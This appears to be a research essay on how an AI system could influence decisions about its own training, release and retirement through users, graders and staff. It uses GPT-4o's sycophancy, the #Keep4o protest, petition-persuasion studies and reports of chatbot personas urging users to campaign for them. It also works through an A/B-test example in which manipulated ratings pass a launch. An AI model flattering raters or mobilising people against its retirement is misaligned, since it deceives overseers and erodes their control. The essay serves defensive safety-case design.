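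These figures do not prove that the distortion caused the approval, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows what they would have thought of a less accommodating reply. A favourable rating also may not change training. To examine that link, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and can supply the reward in training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one that the preference model scored highest. This selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

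So the preference model did not pass on users' apparent taste for such answers, possibly because it was meant to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, but it did not correct for that taste either. OpenAI's update had added users' ratings as a separate reward signal. How much users can shape a model without anyone intending it seems to depend a good deal on how the developer uses their ratings.

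### Deployment: users defend a model

OpenAI gave no notice when it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. Consumer accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). Complaints soon filled a Reddit thread where Sam Altman was answering questions about the new model. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) also reports that customers were cancelling their subscriptions.

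On 8 August, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and thanked users for their feedback "(and the passion!)". By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, and he promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever withdrew it. Free users did not get it back, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. Altman said people's attachment to particular models seemed different from, and stronger than, their attachment to earlier kinds of technology.

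A study of the protest gives a fuller picture of the reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from X, written between 6 and 14 August by 381 accounts. Two researchers read and coded all of them. They found two kinds of investment in GPT-4o:

- Instrumental dependency, in about 13 per cent of posts. These users had built GPT-4o into their work and had spent time learning how to get good results from it. One called it a partner in a creative business.
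- Relational attachment, in about 27 per cent. These users described GPT-4o as a friend, a source of comfort or a unique personality. Some had given it a name.

About 6 per cent of posts expressed both, and well over half expressed neither. Complaints about losing a useful tool are easy to overlook beside the more striking posts. A designer who loses a tool without warning has an ordinary complaint, and would have it whatever GPT-4o's manner towards users.

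The way OpenAI made the change seems to have turned these grievances into a collective protest. Lai found that 27.7 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, such as consent or having a say, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. In posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", the figure was 51.6 per cent. The language of grief and friendship showed no clear increase of this kind.

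The 51.6 per cent comes from only 31 posts, and Lai treats it as suggestive. People who say that a company forced something on them are also close to saying that it violated their rights, so the two measures may partly capture the same complaint. And 381 people who posted on X may not resemble the many users who lost GPT-4o and said nothing. Still, the finding matters for how much influence to attribute to the model, because OpenAI's abrupt withdrawal of GPT-4o did much to create the anger, even though the model's manner may have created the attachment.

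### The protest after August 2025

The protesters never had another success like the one in August. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, follows the campaign up to October 2026. In September 2025, some users discovered that ChatGPT was passing emotional or sensitive conversations to a different model even though they had selected GPT-4o. They started a petition against this. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, explained that it was a safety measure, and OpenAI continued the practice.

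On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so because newer models now had the qualities that users had asked for and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. An older petition to keep the model grew past 20,000 signatures, and people posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions. OpenAI still retired the model as planned. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside its headquarters with several hundred paper cranes.

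Some campaigners disputed the 0.1 per cent figure, arguing that ChatGPT had been switching users to GPT-5 automatically for months and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all. The figure therefore reflected OpenAI's product choices as well as people's preferences. Altman had also said in August that usage would determine how long GPT-4o stayed available, so its supporters knew their usage would count. A developer that wants to use such a figure as evidence of what people want would have to allow for both effects.

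By July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group had called on OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under an open licence, or at least to promise not to delete them. It argued that OpenAI had rated the model as low-risk for cyber-security, biological threats and autonomy. OpenAI had not replied by October. It has since announced that two remaining date-stamped versions of GPT-4o, which developers use through its API, will shut down on 14 January 2027.

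Dassanayake and colleagues want to prevent an AI from persuading an employee to copy its weights. If OpenAI had agreed to the coalition's request, GPT-4o's weights would have left the company with its approval, after pressure from people who were fond of the model. That might have been harmless for GPT-4o, but a safety case that covered only employees would not cover similar pressure to release a much more dangerous model.

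User protest can affect when a company retires a model, but it does not determine the decision. In August, users' attachment to a model delayed its retirement by about six months. In February, a petition with over 20,000 signatures failed to delay the retirement.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that a critic, Terre, saw the movement as evidence that GPT-4o had influenced its users in ways that made them resist its retirement. This could be true even if the model did not intend it. Training rewarded answers that people liked, those answers made people attached to the model, and their attachment led them to defend it.

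The timing in August is also evidence against GPT-4o having had a strategy. OpenAI withdrew it from most users without warning, so most of them could not talk to it in ChatGPT during the protest that brought it back. Any influence it had on them came from earlier conversations. After it returned, it could have encouraged users to defend it for six months. We can't tell from the posts Lai studied whether it did, because they show what users said about GPT-4o, not what it said to them.

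量子位 reports that Anthropic interviews its models before retiring them. In its interview, Claude Opus 3 said it wanted to go on writing down its thoughts, and a few weeks later Anthropic gave it a blog. Because Anthropic had asked the question and knew the answer came from the model, the company could decide how much weight to give it. By contrast, when a preference reaches a company through thousands of customers, nobody can easily tell how much of it began with the model.

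### Policy: from a conversation to a petition

Many chatbot users also vote, work for public bodies or campaign for causes. Some are politicians, and Sharma and colleagues cite signs that British MPs have used AI to help with their speeches.

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions, but a politician is more likely to notice what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant in the main group spent about seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic. To count as having signed, a participant had to visit a separate website, enter a name and email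 address, and submit the form.

The conversations increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The second experiment compared eight strategies, all of which increased signing. The most effective strategy let the model freely combine the other seven and increased the share by 23.7 points.

The strategies that were best at changing opinions differed from those that were best at getting signatures. Giving people many facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst of the eight ways to get them to sign, though it still added 16.2 points. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

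Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that persuading someone and getting them to act are different processes, partly because the two effects were uncorrelated across strategies. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because with only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The difference between supporters and non-supporters is stronger evidence because it is based on thousands of individual participants.

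If they are right, a developer could easily test for the wrong thing. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions, for example, would reveal little about whether the model could mobilise people who already agreed with it. The #Keep4o protesters did not need to be convinced that GPT-4o was worth keeping. A test for deception could also miss this kind of influence, because a model can mobilise supporters without saying anything false.

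The experiments have clear limits. The researchers paid people to sit through the conversation, but most people would not give a campaigning chatbot seven minutes of their time. Signing a petition takes very little effort. The most important limit is that the models were told to persuade, so the results show what they can do on instruction but not whether a chatbot would push a political cause without being told to. The researchers also did not measure whether any of the eight petitions changed a policy.

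People can be just as persuasive as AI in some settings, so it is unclear how much AI adds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots with human advocates on immigration and the minimum wage. The chatbots shifted opinions by an average of 0.203 scale points, and the humans by 0.135. But participants had a conversation with the chatbot and only watched a short video of the human, so the format may explain some of the difference.

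Warning users that a chatbot is trying to persuade them seems to make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), each participant discussed one of 60 British policy positions with a persuasive chatbot. Some of them first saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. The researchers had chosen these issues because an earlier experiment had found strong effects on them.

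A developer could include such warnings in a safety case, but they would protect only the person talking to the chatbot. If a participant repeats the chatbot's argument to a neighbour or a local councillor, that person never sees the card. Somebody must also know what the chatbot is trying to do in order to write the warning. A model may have acquired a lean (a consistent tendency to favour one of several defensible options) in training, without any instruction that a card could display.

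### Users who campaign for an AI

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay, contains the most direct reports of people campaigning at a chatbot's urging. It draws on hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners believed they had awakened a personality in a chatbot. Nearly all the cases seemed to begin with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o. According to the essay, the personality would then start a project and the user would help with it. Some users posted long manifestos written by the chatbot. Others shared prompts for awakening similar personalities in other people's chatbots, or campaigned for AI rights.

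Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to get their ideas into the training data of later models. That would be another path to training, through public web pages instead of ratings, but the essay does not show that it worked.

These cases deserve attention because they are the only ones here in which a chatbot seems to have asked for the outcome, but the evidence is informal. The author found few full transcripts. In many of those, the user had begun with a prompt from the internet meant to produce such a personality, so it is hard to separate what the chatbot urged from what the user had requested. Even a manifesto that states a purpose may continue a story that the user started. The author regards the personalities as agents with interests of their own, but notes that biological parasites usually harm their hosts without intending to.

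According to the essay, the cases multiplied at the start of April 2025, more than three weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so the update does not explain the initial rise. The author suspects an earlier change to GPT-4o, from 27 March.

The essay expresses relatively little concern about users' campaigning for AI rights, which it describes as mostly open and honest and typically consistent with what the user already valued. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that their chatbots were most successful at getting people to act when those people already agreed. This also makes the users' campaigns hard to classify, because a person can sincerely hold a view and still not have acted on it without a chatbot.

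Sharma and colleagues found something similar on a small scale in a group of about 50 Claude conversations where the user had adopted a false belief. The beliefs concerned many subjects, including AI consciousness and corporate abuse. The users' actions included cancelling subscriptions, writing documents and preparing public announcements. To protect privacy, the researchers published only a summary of the group, which does not match beliefs to actions. A user who cancelled a subscription may therefore have done so on Claude's behalf, or because of a supposed plot by a phone company. Neither this study nor the essay identifies a law, a vote or an official decision that changed as a result.

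## If each group of people is covered separately, what is left out?

In principle, covering each group separately leaves nothing out. An AI system affects the world only through its outputs, so if it manipulates nobody and nothing that receives them, manipulation cannot begin to affect any decision. A developer who can establish this does not need to trace petitions, usage figures or votes.

### A proof that partners could be enough

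The argument needs three premises:

- The list names every recipient of the AI's outputs, including other AI systems.
- The AI manipulates none of them. A low rate is not enough.
- "Manipulate" covers any improper change in what a recipient does or passes on, even one that does the recipient no harm.

Compare the real world with an imaginary one in which the AI's outputs contain no manipulation and everything else starts out the same. Let Y be everything the recipients do and pass on in the real world, and Y₀ the same thing in the imaginary one. Let W be everything else that bears on a protected decision D, such as whether to release a model. The AI does not affect W, so the decision depends on the AI only through Y:

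D = g(Y, W)

If the premises hold, Y equals Y₀, so g(Y, W) equals g(Y₀, W) and the decision is the same in both worlds. The function g can contain any number of intermediaries, and the developer doesn't have to know who they are. If the AI keeps producing outputs while the decision is being made, the developer can repeat the step for each output.

Information theory has a related result, the data processing inequality. When a message reaches a decision-maker only through an intermediary, the decision-maker cannot learn more about it than the intermediary passed on. But even if a developer gets the rate for each person close to zero, the information passed on by many people can still be large in total. Suppose the behaviour of each of 4 million users carries a thousandth of a bit of information about the AI's outputs. If they respond independently, their behaviour together could carry up to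 4,000 bits, more than the one bit needed for a yes-or-no decision.

### Who receives the output?

Dassanayake and colleagues want the people in a developer's tests to be at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee. That standard is demanding, but it covers only employees.

People who read AI-written text but never use a chatbot are easy to miss. Sharma and colleagues found many conversations in which Claude wrote complete messages, job applications or legal documents, and users appeared to adopt them with little or no change. Recipients of such messages read the AI's output directly, perhaps without knowing it. The researchers also imagine a resident, short of time, who asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and they question whether the comment reflects the resident's own values. For a safety case that protects the planning decision, the comment's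 effect on the official who reads it matters too, especially if the same model drafted hundreds of others. The researchers classified conversations one at a time, so they could not tell from their data what happened to the readers.

Some recipients of a model's answers are other AI systems. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and a grader that makes the same mistake as the other model marks it as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, rather than the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models used as graders also inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

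This shows that an output can affect a test score, and through it a launch, without any person reading the output, though it isn't manipulation in the ordinary sense. A list of staff, overseers and users would omit the grader. The developer could easily add it, but would then have to explain what manipulating a grader means. It would be more practical to claim that the grader's marks agree with those of human experts on a sample of answers.

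Under the proof, the list can leave out people who hear about an output second-hand only if the direct recipients are wholly unaffected. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan et al., 2026) exposed 120 participants to manipulative and neutral AI responses, then showed them anonymised accounts of earlier participants' decisions, and reports that the influence spread through these accounts. The evidence is weak, because the measure of spread comes from weights in the paper's model of the participants, not from a count of changed decisions. Still, few manipulation tests include second-hand readers.

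### Influence that does its target no harm

If a model flatters a user into giving a mediocre answer a thumbs-up, the user may leave happy and no worse off, but the developer gets a misleading rating. A test for harm to the user will not count this effect on the developer.

Google DeepMind's test for manipulation shows how easily that can happen. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever a model tries to bypass a person's reasoning. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the resulting change is against that person's interests. By this definition, the flattered user has suffered no outcome harm.

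The measure of process harm might also miss the flattery, because flattery is not among the eight cues it counts, which include appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. A model could therefore win undeserved approval in every conversation without this measure detecting it.

Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "dyadic", meaning that it takes place between two parties. That is a sensible way to detect an attempt, but the harm can fall on somebody else, such as the people who have to use a model launched partly because of misleading ratings. The researchers recognise that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, and they designed their experiments to detect small effects.

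A developer could close much of this gap with a different test. It could give some users a flattering answer and others a plain answer with the same content, then compare the ratings. Any difference would count against the model whether or not it harmed the users.

### A launch test with four million ratings

The zero-rate requirement is much harder to meet. To be 99 per cent confident that a model manipulates fewer than one user in 4 million, a developer would need about 18 million independent trials in which no one is manipulated. Ethical concerns also make it difficult to test manipulation in realistic settings, and researchers have a limited understanding of how AI manipulation works, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

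Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy. Even when they told it not to deceive and didn't tell it to use manipulative cues, 8.8 per cent of its responses contained at least one such cue. They also found that the frequency of cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds, so a developer can't assume that a model that uses few cues has little effect.

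In 0.048 per cent of ordinary Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. They think these figures are probably too low, because many users would never tell the chatbot that this had happened.

In practice, a safety case has to tolerate some manipulation. Suppose a developer uses the 0.1 per cent passing mark from Dassanayake and colleagues to limit the share of users a model manipulates, then runs an A/B test to decide whether to launch a new model. Half the users get the current model and half get the new one, and each group gives 4 million ratings. Without manipulation, 50 per cent of the ratings in each group would be good.

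The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce between the two groups:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,000,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 4,000,000) ≈ 0.00035, or 0.035 percentage points

Now suppose the candidate manipulates 0.09 per cent of its users into changing a bad rating to a good one. That is 3,600 people, and the limit allows 4,000. The candidate's approval rate rises from 50 to 50.09 per cent:

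0.09 / 0.035 ≈ 2.5 standard errors

By convention, a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors is statistically significant, so a candidate model that is no better than the current one should appear significantly better only 2.5 per cent of the time. With these 3,600 changed ratings, it would do so about 72 per cent of the time, even though the developer had kept within its limit.

The example depends on several assumptions:

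- Each user gives one rating, independently of the others. If some users give many, the test contains less information than the number of ratings suggests, and the standard error is larger.
- All 3,600 users would otherwise have given a bad rating. If the model manipulated users at random, about half would have approved anyway, and the shift would be about 1.3 standard errors.
- Only the candidate manipulates users. If the current model did so at the same rate, the two effects would cancel in the comparison.
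- The developer relies on whether the difference is significant.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. A developer could reasonably refuse to launch a model for a gain of only 0.09 percentage points. Requiring a gain of at least half a point would prevent this particular mistake, although manipulation could still push a result over the new threshold if it was already close. But some developers test many small updates and keep the ones that raise ratings. They would tend to keep updates that raise ratings through manipulation, at least until the rate of manipulation reached the limit.

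A larger test also makes the manipulation more likely to decide the result, because collecting more ratings reduces the random error but not the shift. With 40,000 ratings in each group, the standard error would be about 0.35 points, and the same manipulation would shift the result by only a quarter of a standard error. The experiments meant to detect manipulation are far smaller. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people and divided them among three conditions. Even if they pooled all their studies, the standard error for a comparison like this one would be about 1.2 points, which is too large to detect an effect of 0.09 points.

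Real rankings can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Leading developers use its results to evaluate and design models. Removing just two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. The researchers had searched for the most influential votes, and the top two models were close, so removing two random votes would almost never have this effect. MT-bench, a smaller comparison with carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Its leader changed only after the researchers removed 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.74 per cent.

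### Why shared nudges add up

The 3,600 users matter because the model pushed all of them in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to change a bad rating to a good one or the reverse, the changes would mostly have canceled, leaving a typical imbalance of √3,600, or 60 ratings. That is 0.0015 percentage points, far too small to affect the test.

The same reasoning applies to opinions or votes. Suppose an AI nudges each of N users by b + eᵢ. The lean b is the same for everyone, while eᵢ varies randomly from one user to the next, with an average of zero and a typical size of s. The average nudge across all users is then:

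b + a random part of typical size s/√N

Suppose there are a million users and s, the typical size of the random part in one conversation, is 1 point on some scale of opinion. The random part of the average is then about 0.001 points, while a lean of 0.1 points stays at 0.1 points however many users there are. The lean would be hard to notice in any single conversation, because the random part there is ten times larger.

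A thousand human advisers usually have a variety of leans, whereas copies of one model share the same weights and so tend to share the same lean. Different models can have similar leans too. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared several chatbots with established voting guides. According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the chatbots recommended either the far-right PVV (about 30 per cent) or the green-left GroenLinks-PvdA (about 25 per cent) in over 56 per cent of cases. International IDEA, an organisation that supports democracy, reports that the chatbots often did this whatever policy preferences the user had expressed, and that the authority did not think the bias was deliberate.

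A check for a left-wing or right-wing lean might have missed this, because the two parties are on opposite sides and had similar shares. The other parties lost out. It is unclear how many votes this could have moved, because most people did not plan to ask AI for advice. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reported that 17.2 per cent of respondents aged 18 to 34 were likely to use AI for political advice, compared with 5.9 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

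Consulting several models may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect correlation. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three forecasts would reduce the spread of the errors by about 42 per cent if the errors were independent, but by only about 8 per cent at a correlation of 0.77. The models are now old, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, so newer ones are not necessarily more independent.

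These correlations need careful interpretation, because two forecasters who answer "about 50 per cent" to every question will have almost perfectly correlated errors simply from being surprised by the same events. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that a finding of too much agreement depends on how much agreement one chooses to expect, and can change drastically with that choice. Correlated errors also make it less likely that one model's lean will cancel another's, but they are not themselves a lean on any particular decision.

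A shared lean matters only if it also affects the decision. Spiro tested whether experienced forecasters on the website Metaculus had absorbed the models' errors after the launch of ChatGPT, and found no detectable effect across 179 questions. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it does not rule one out. Spiro also points out that Metaculus combines forecasts by taking a weighted median, which barely moves when a small minority of forecasters copy an AI. By contrast, every changed rating moves the approval rate in an A/B test.

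### What a stricter list could fix

A developer can keep covering each group separately and still fill many of the gaps. It can add AI graders and the readers of AI-drafted documents to the list of groups, although it will never identify everyone who reads text a user posts online. It can count influence that does not harm its target. It can also measure the average effect on a whole group, which would reveal a lean too small to see in any one conversation.

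Separate claims about each group would still miss effects that add up across groups. Suppose a launch committee gives equal weight to users' ratings, an AI grader's score and a staff memo drafted with the model's help, and the model pushes each one by one standard error in its own favour. None of these shifts would look unusual alone. But if the three inputs have independent random errors of equal size, their average moves by √3, or about 1.7, of its own standard errors. To notice this, the developer has to know that all three reach the same committee.

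A stricter list also cannot supply the right limit for each group. Suppose the developer in the A/B example wants manipulation to shift the result by no more than a tenth of a standard error. It could then tolerate only about 140 manipulated users among 4 million, or 0.0035 per cent. With 40,000 ratings in each group, the same standard would allow 0.035 per cent, and a rule that required a large gain before launch might allow even more. A limit that is strict enough for one decision can be far too loose for another, so to set it the developer must know which decision the users' ratings will affect, how many ratings will count and how close the result is likely to be.

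## What would a safety case built on decisions contain?

No published AI safety case appears to define its coverage by naming decisions and tracing how the AI could influence them through people other than the decision-makers. This approach is still a proposal, but a developer could build most of it from methods that safety and security engineers already use.

A safety case built on decisions would also fit an existing template. In the six-step framework of Clymer and colleagues, a developer replaces the vague claim that its AI won't cause a catastrophe with a list of specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the server. "The AI manipulates the decision to release its successor" could be one of them. In the final steps, the developer assesses what each part of the system could do alone and then what the parts could do together, which suits influence that builds up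 across several people. But Clymer and colleagues treat users as part of the system's surroundings, so the developer would have to extend the analysis to cover influence that passes through them.

### The procedure

A developer would take five steps:

1. List the protected decisions.
2. For each one, record who decides, on what inputs, by what threshold, and how easily someone could reverse the result.
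3. Trace each input backwards to every point where the AI's output enters.
4. State a claim about the decision as a whole.
5. Attach an argument to each path, or to each group of similar paths.

The list of protected decisions should probably start with those about the AI itself, such as decisions about its training reward, safety limits, release and retirement. An AI with goals of its own would have the most reason to influence these. The list also has to stay short enough to use. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) suggests grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, and this list could follow the same rule.

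It can be hard to find out who makes a decision. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to reconstruct how a generic AI developer is governed. They found that the documents named nobody responsible for four kinds of action, including pausing or restricting a model and assessing catastrophic risk. The documents also named someone who could widen a deployment but nobody who could narrow it. Companies may well have assigned these roles privately, but a safety case would have to name the people. Feakins and colleagues add another role from older industries, the risk owner, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

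A numerical threshold makes a decision easier to analyse, because the developer can work out how large an error would change the result. How easily a decision can be reversed depends on people as well as technology. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o within days of the sycophantic update, but users' attachment later delayed the model's retirement by about six months. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them.

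The developer traces an input backwards by asking who produced it, what that person read, and which tools they used, then repeating the questions for each answer. The search has to include records that nobody wrote, such as usage figures, and choices made long before the meeting, such as the passing mark for a test. Paths multiply quickly, so the developer would group them by the input through which they reach the decision.

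The claim in step four might read, "During this release round, the AI will not manipulate the release decision through any chain of people or records, and reversing its lean would change the probability of release by at most 5 percentage points." The parts about manipulation and probability need different evidence.

The developer can use different arguments for different paths. If an AI drafts a report, the developer might rely on control, by having someone check the draft against the raw results. A trustworthiness argument could cover many paths at once, since an AI that never tries to manipulate anyone needs no blocking, but it would not cover a bias the AI acquired by accident. Deference is awkward because if the developer releases a model on an AI adviser's word, the adviser's opinion becomes an input to the protected decision, and the developer has to trace and defend that path too.

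To complete the argument, the developer must support two side-claims, that it has found all the important inputs and that the paths remain safe when they act together. It must also keep the list of paths up to date, because a team may create a new path without telling anyone, for example by starting to use AI to summarise customer complaints. Feakins and colleagues describe the hazard log, a running record of known hazards and the action each one requires, and a log of paths could work the same way.

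### Defining influence on a decision

Suppose a developer could build two versions of an AI that differ only in their lean. One favours releasing new models promptly (L = 1) and the other favours more testing (L = 0). A coin toss determines which version the company uses. Let D = 1 if the company releases a particular model and D = 0 if it waits. The AI's influence on the decision is:

P(D = 1 | do(L = 1)) − P(D = 1 | do(L = 0))

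If the company would release the model with probability 0.60 when L = 1 and 0.53 when L = 0, the influence is 7 percentage points.

The do-notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose causal models use an equation to determine each variable from its causes. As Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) explain in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do(L = 1) means replacing the equation for L with the constant 1. The variables that L affects then respond, but those that affect L stay the same.

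Merely observing companies could give a very different answer. Suppose companies in a hurry release 90 per cent of their models and tune their assistants to favour release, while patient companies release 50 per cent and tune theirs to favour testing. The release rate would be 40 points higher where L = 1 even if nobody read the assistants' output. A coin toss removes this problem because it is unrelated to how hurried a company is.

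The formula gives a total effect, which includes every path from the AI to the decision, whereas a path-specific effect includes only chosen paths. Pearl set out the idea in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), first presented in 2001. To calculate a path-specific effect, one changes the lean along the chosen paths only, while everything else responds as if the lean had not changed.

Separate path effects can be badly misleading. Suppose a committee releases a model only if a staff memo and a report on user feedback are both favourable, and each is favourable only if the AI's lean towards release has influenced it. Write D(m, u) for the decision when the memo reflects lean m and the feedback reflects lean u:

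- Memo alone: D(1, 0) − D(0, 0) = 0
- Feedback alone: D(0, 1) − D(0, 0) = 0
- Total: D(1, 1) − D(0, 0) = 1

A developer who tested each path separately would find no influence, even though the lean determines the outcome. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) gives a way to split the total effect into parts that add up to it. The effect along the memo path is still 0, but the effect along all other paths becomes D(1, 1) − D(1, 0) = 1, because the calculation now starts with a favourable memo.

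No experiment can isolate some of these effects without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which implies that this problem arises when the same intermediary is on both the chosen path and another path. For example, a head of safety might read a draft by the AI, write the memo, and then discuss the draft with the product team. To isolate the memo path, an experimenter would need the head of safety to have read one version of the draft when writing the memo and another when talking to the product team.

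For these reasons, the numerical claim should concern the total effect on the decision. The individual paths are more useful for finding safeguards.

### What a small effect leaves open

The AI could have manipulated people even if its effect on the decision was small. It might conceal the same defect in the new model whether it favors or opposes release. The deception would then raise the probability of release equally in both cases and disappear when the developer subtracts one probability from the other. The AI might also frighten some members of a committee into supporting release and annoy as many others into opposing it. Or the committee might have been certain to release the model anyway, so that the AI could deceive every member without changing the result.

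A large effect does not show manipulation either. An AI that favours more testing might look harder for problems, find a real flaw in the evaluation and explain it honestly. The company would then be right to wait. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, in which honest arguments lead the person to authentically endorse a new belief, although researchers dispute the distinction in practice. The formula does not separate the two, because it records only how often the decision changes.

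The limit is still useful because it caps how far this particular lean could steer the decision, whether or not the influence counts as manipulation. An unexpectedly large effect also gives the developer a reason to examine the paths more closely.

### Four borrowed methods

Recording who decides, and on what information, is a central part of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complex systems. In the four steps Leveson and Thomas describe, the analyst chooses which losses to prevent, draws the system as a set of control loops, looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and works out why they might occur. In each loop, a controller (a person or software) acts on a process according to a model of the process's current state, and feedback updates that model.

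Leveson and Thomas use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to show why this matters. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, its leg sensors produced a false signal of a kind engineers expected. The software's requirements did not mention the signal, so the software treated it as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. No component had broken. A release committee could fail in much the same way if every member followed the rules but relied on a distorted test score.

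STPA also covers actions that come too late. One hazard Carlucci and colleagues identify is that an order to shut down an AI arrives after the harmful output. A safety case should therefore protect a decision against manipulation that delays it, as well as manipulation that secures approval.

The analogy with STPA is weaker outside the company. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the system's boundary around the parts its designers can at least partly control, and Carlucci and colleagues drew theirs at the edge of the developer's organisation. GPT-4o's users were outside any such boundary when they campaigned to bring the model back. STPA also doesn't supply probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues declined even to rank their hazards because the operational data they needed were not public. They acknowledge that other analysts could have drawn a different control structure from the same documents.

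The idea of starting with what needs protection comes from computer security. Shostack, in *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, describes three starting points for threat modelling: the assets worth protecting, the likely attackers, and the design of the software. Starting from attackers works well against an army with a known doctrine but less well against anonymous hackers. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, similarly start from selected data and model attack and defence around them.

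An advantage of treating a decision as the asset is that the developer doesn't need to know whether the AI wants to change the decision, or wants anything at all. But Shostack is wary of assets. People who list every server as an asset soon lose track of what an attacker would want, and Microsoft, where Shostack worked, usually started from the software's design. A list that called every meeting a protected decision would have the same problem. A company also can't simply lock a decision like a password file, because a good decision needs outside influence.

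The closest technique for tracing paths is information-flow tracking, in which software labels data from a chosen source and copies the label to everything it computes from that data. A developer could label AI-written text this way and see which reports contain it. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a version that needs only a whiteboard. Engineers draw the programs, the data stores, the people or systems outside, and the data flows between them. They then mark trust boundaries, where data passes between parts with different levels of privilege. A diagram typically has 10 to 150 elements.

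One of Shostack's open problems is particularly relevant to user feedback. Software that has checked that some data form a valid email can trust them as an email, but not for every other purpose. Similarly, a million favourable ratings may be good evidence that people enjoy a chatbot but poor evidence that it is safe. The diagram could state which claims each input to the committee's papers may support.

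AI influence is difficult to trace when it passes through people. Shostack calls modelling users tremendously challenging and says that doing it badly leads to problems such as phishing. A label can stay attached to a paragraph copied from one file to another, but not to an idea that an engineer picked up from a chatbot and repeated in a meeting three months later. If the developer instead labels everything written by anyone who uses AI, nearly every document will carry the label, and the label will no longer distinguish important paths of influence from trivial ones.

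Causal influence diagrams show an agent's actions, its goals and the parts of the world between them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses them to identify what an agent may have an incentive to observe or control, and so which points need extra protection. An agent taking a single action can have an incentive to control something only if the diagram has a causal path from the action, through that thing, to the agent's reward. Developers could therefore check whether a release decision affects anything they train the model to maximise.

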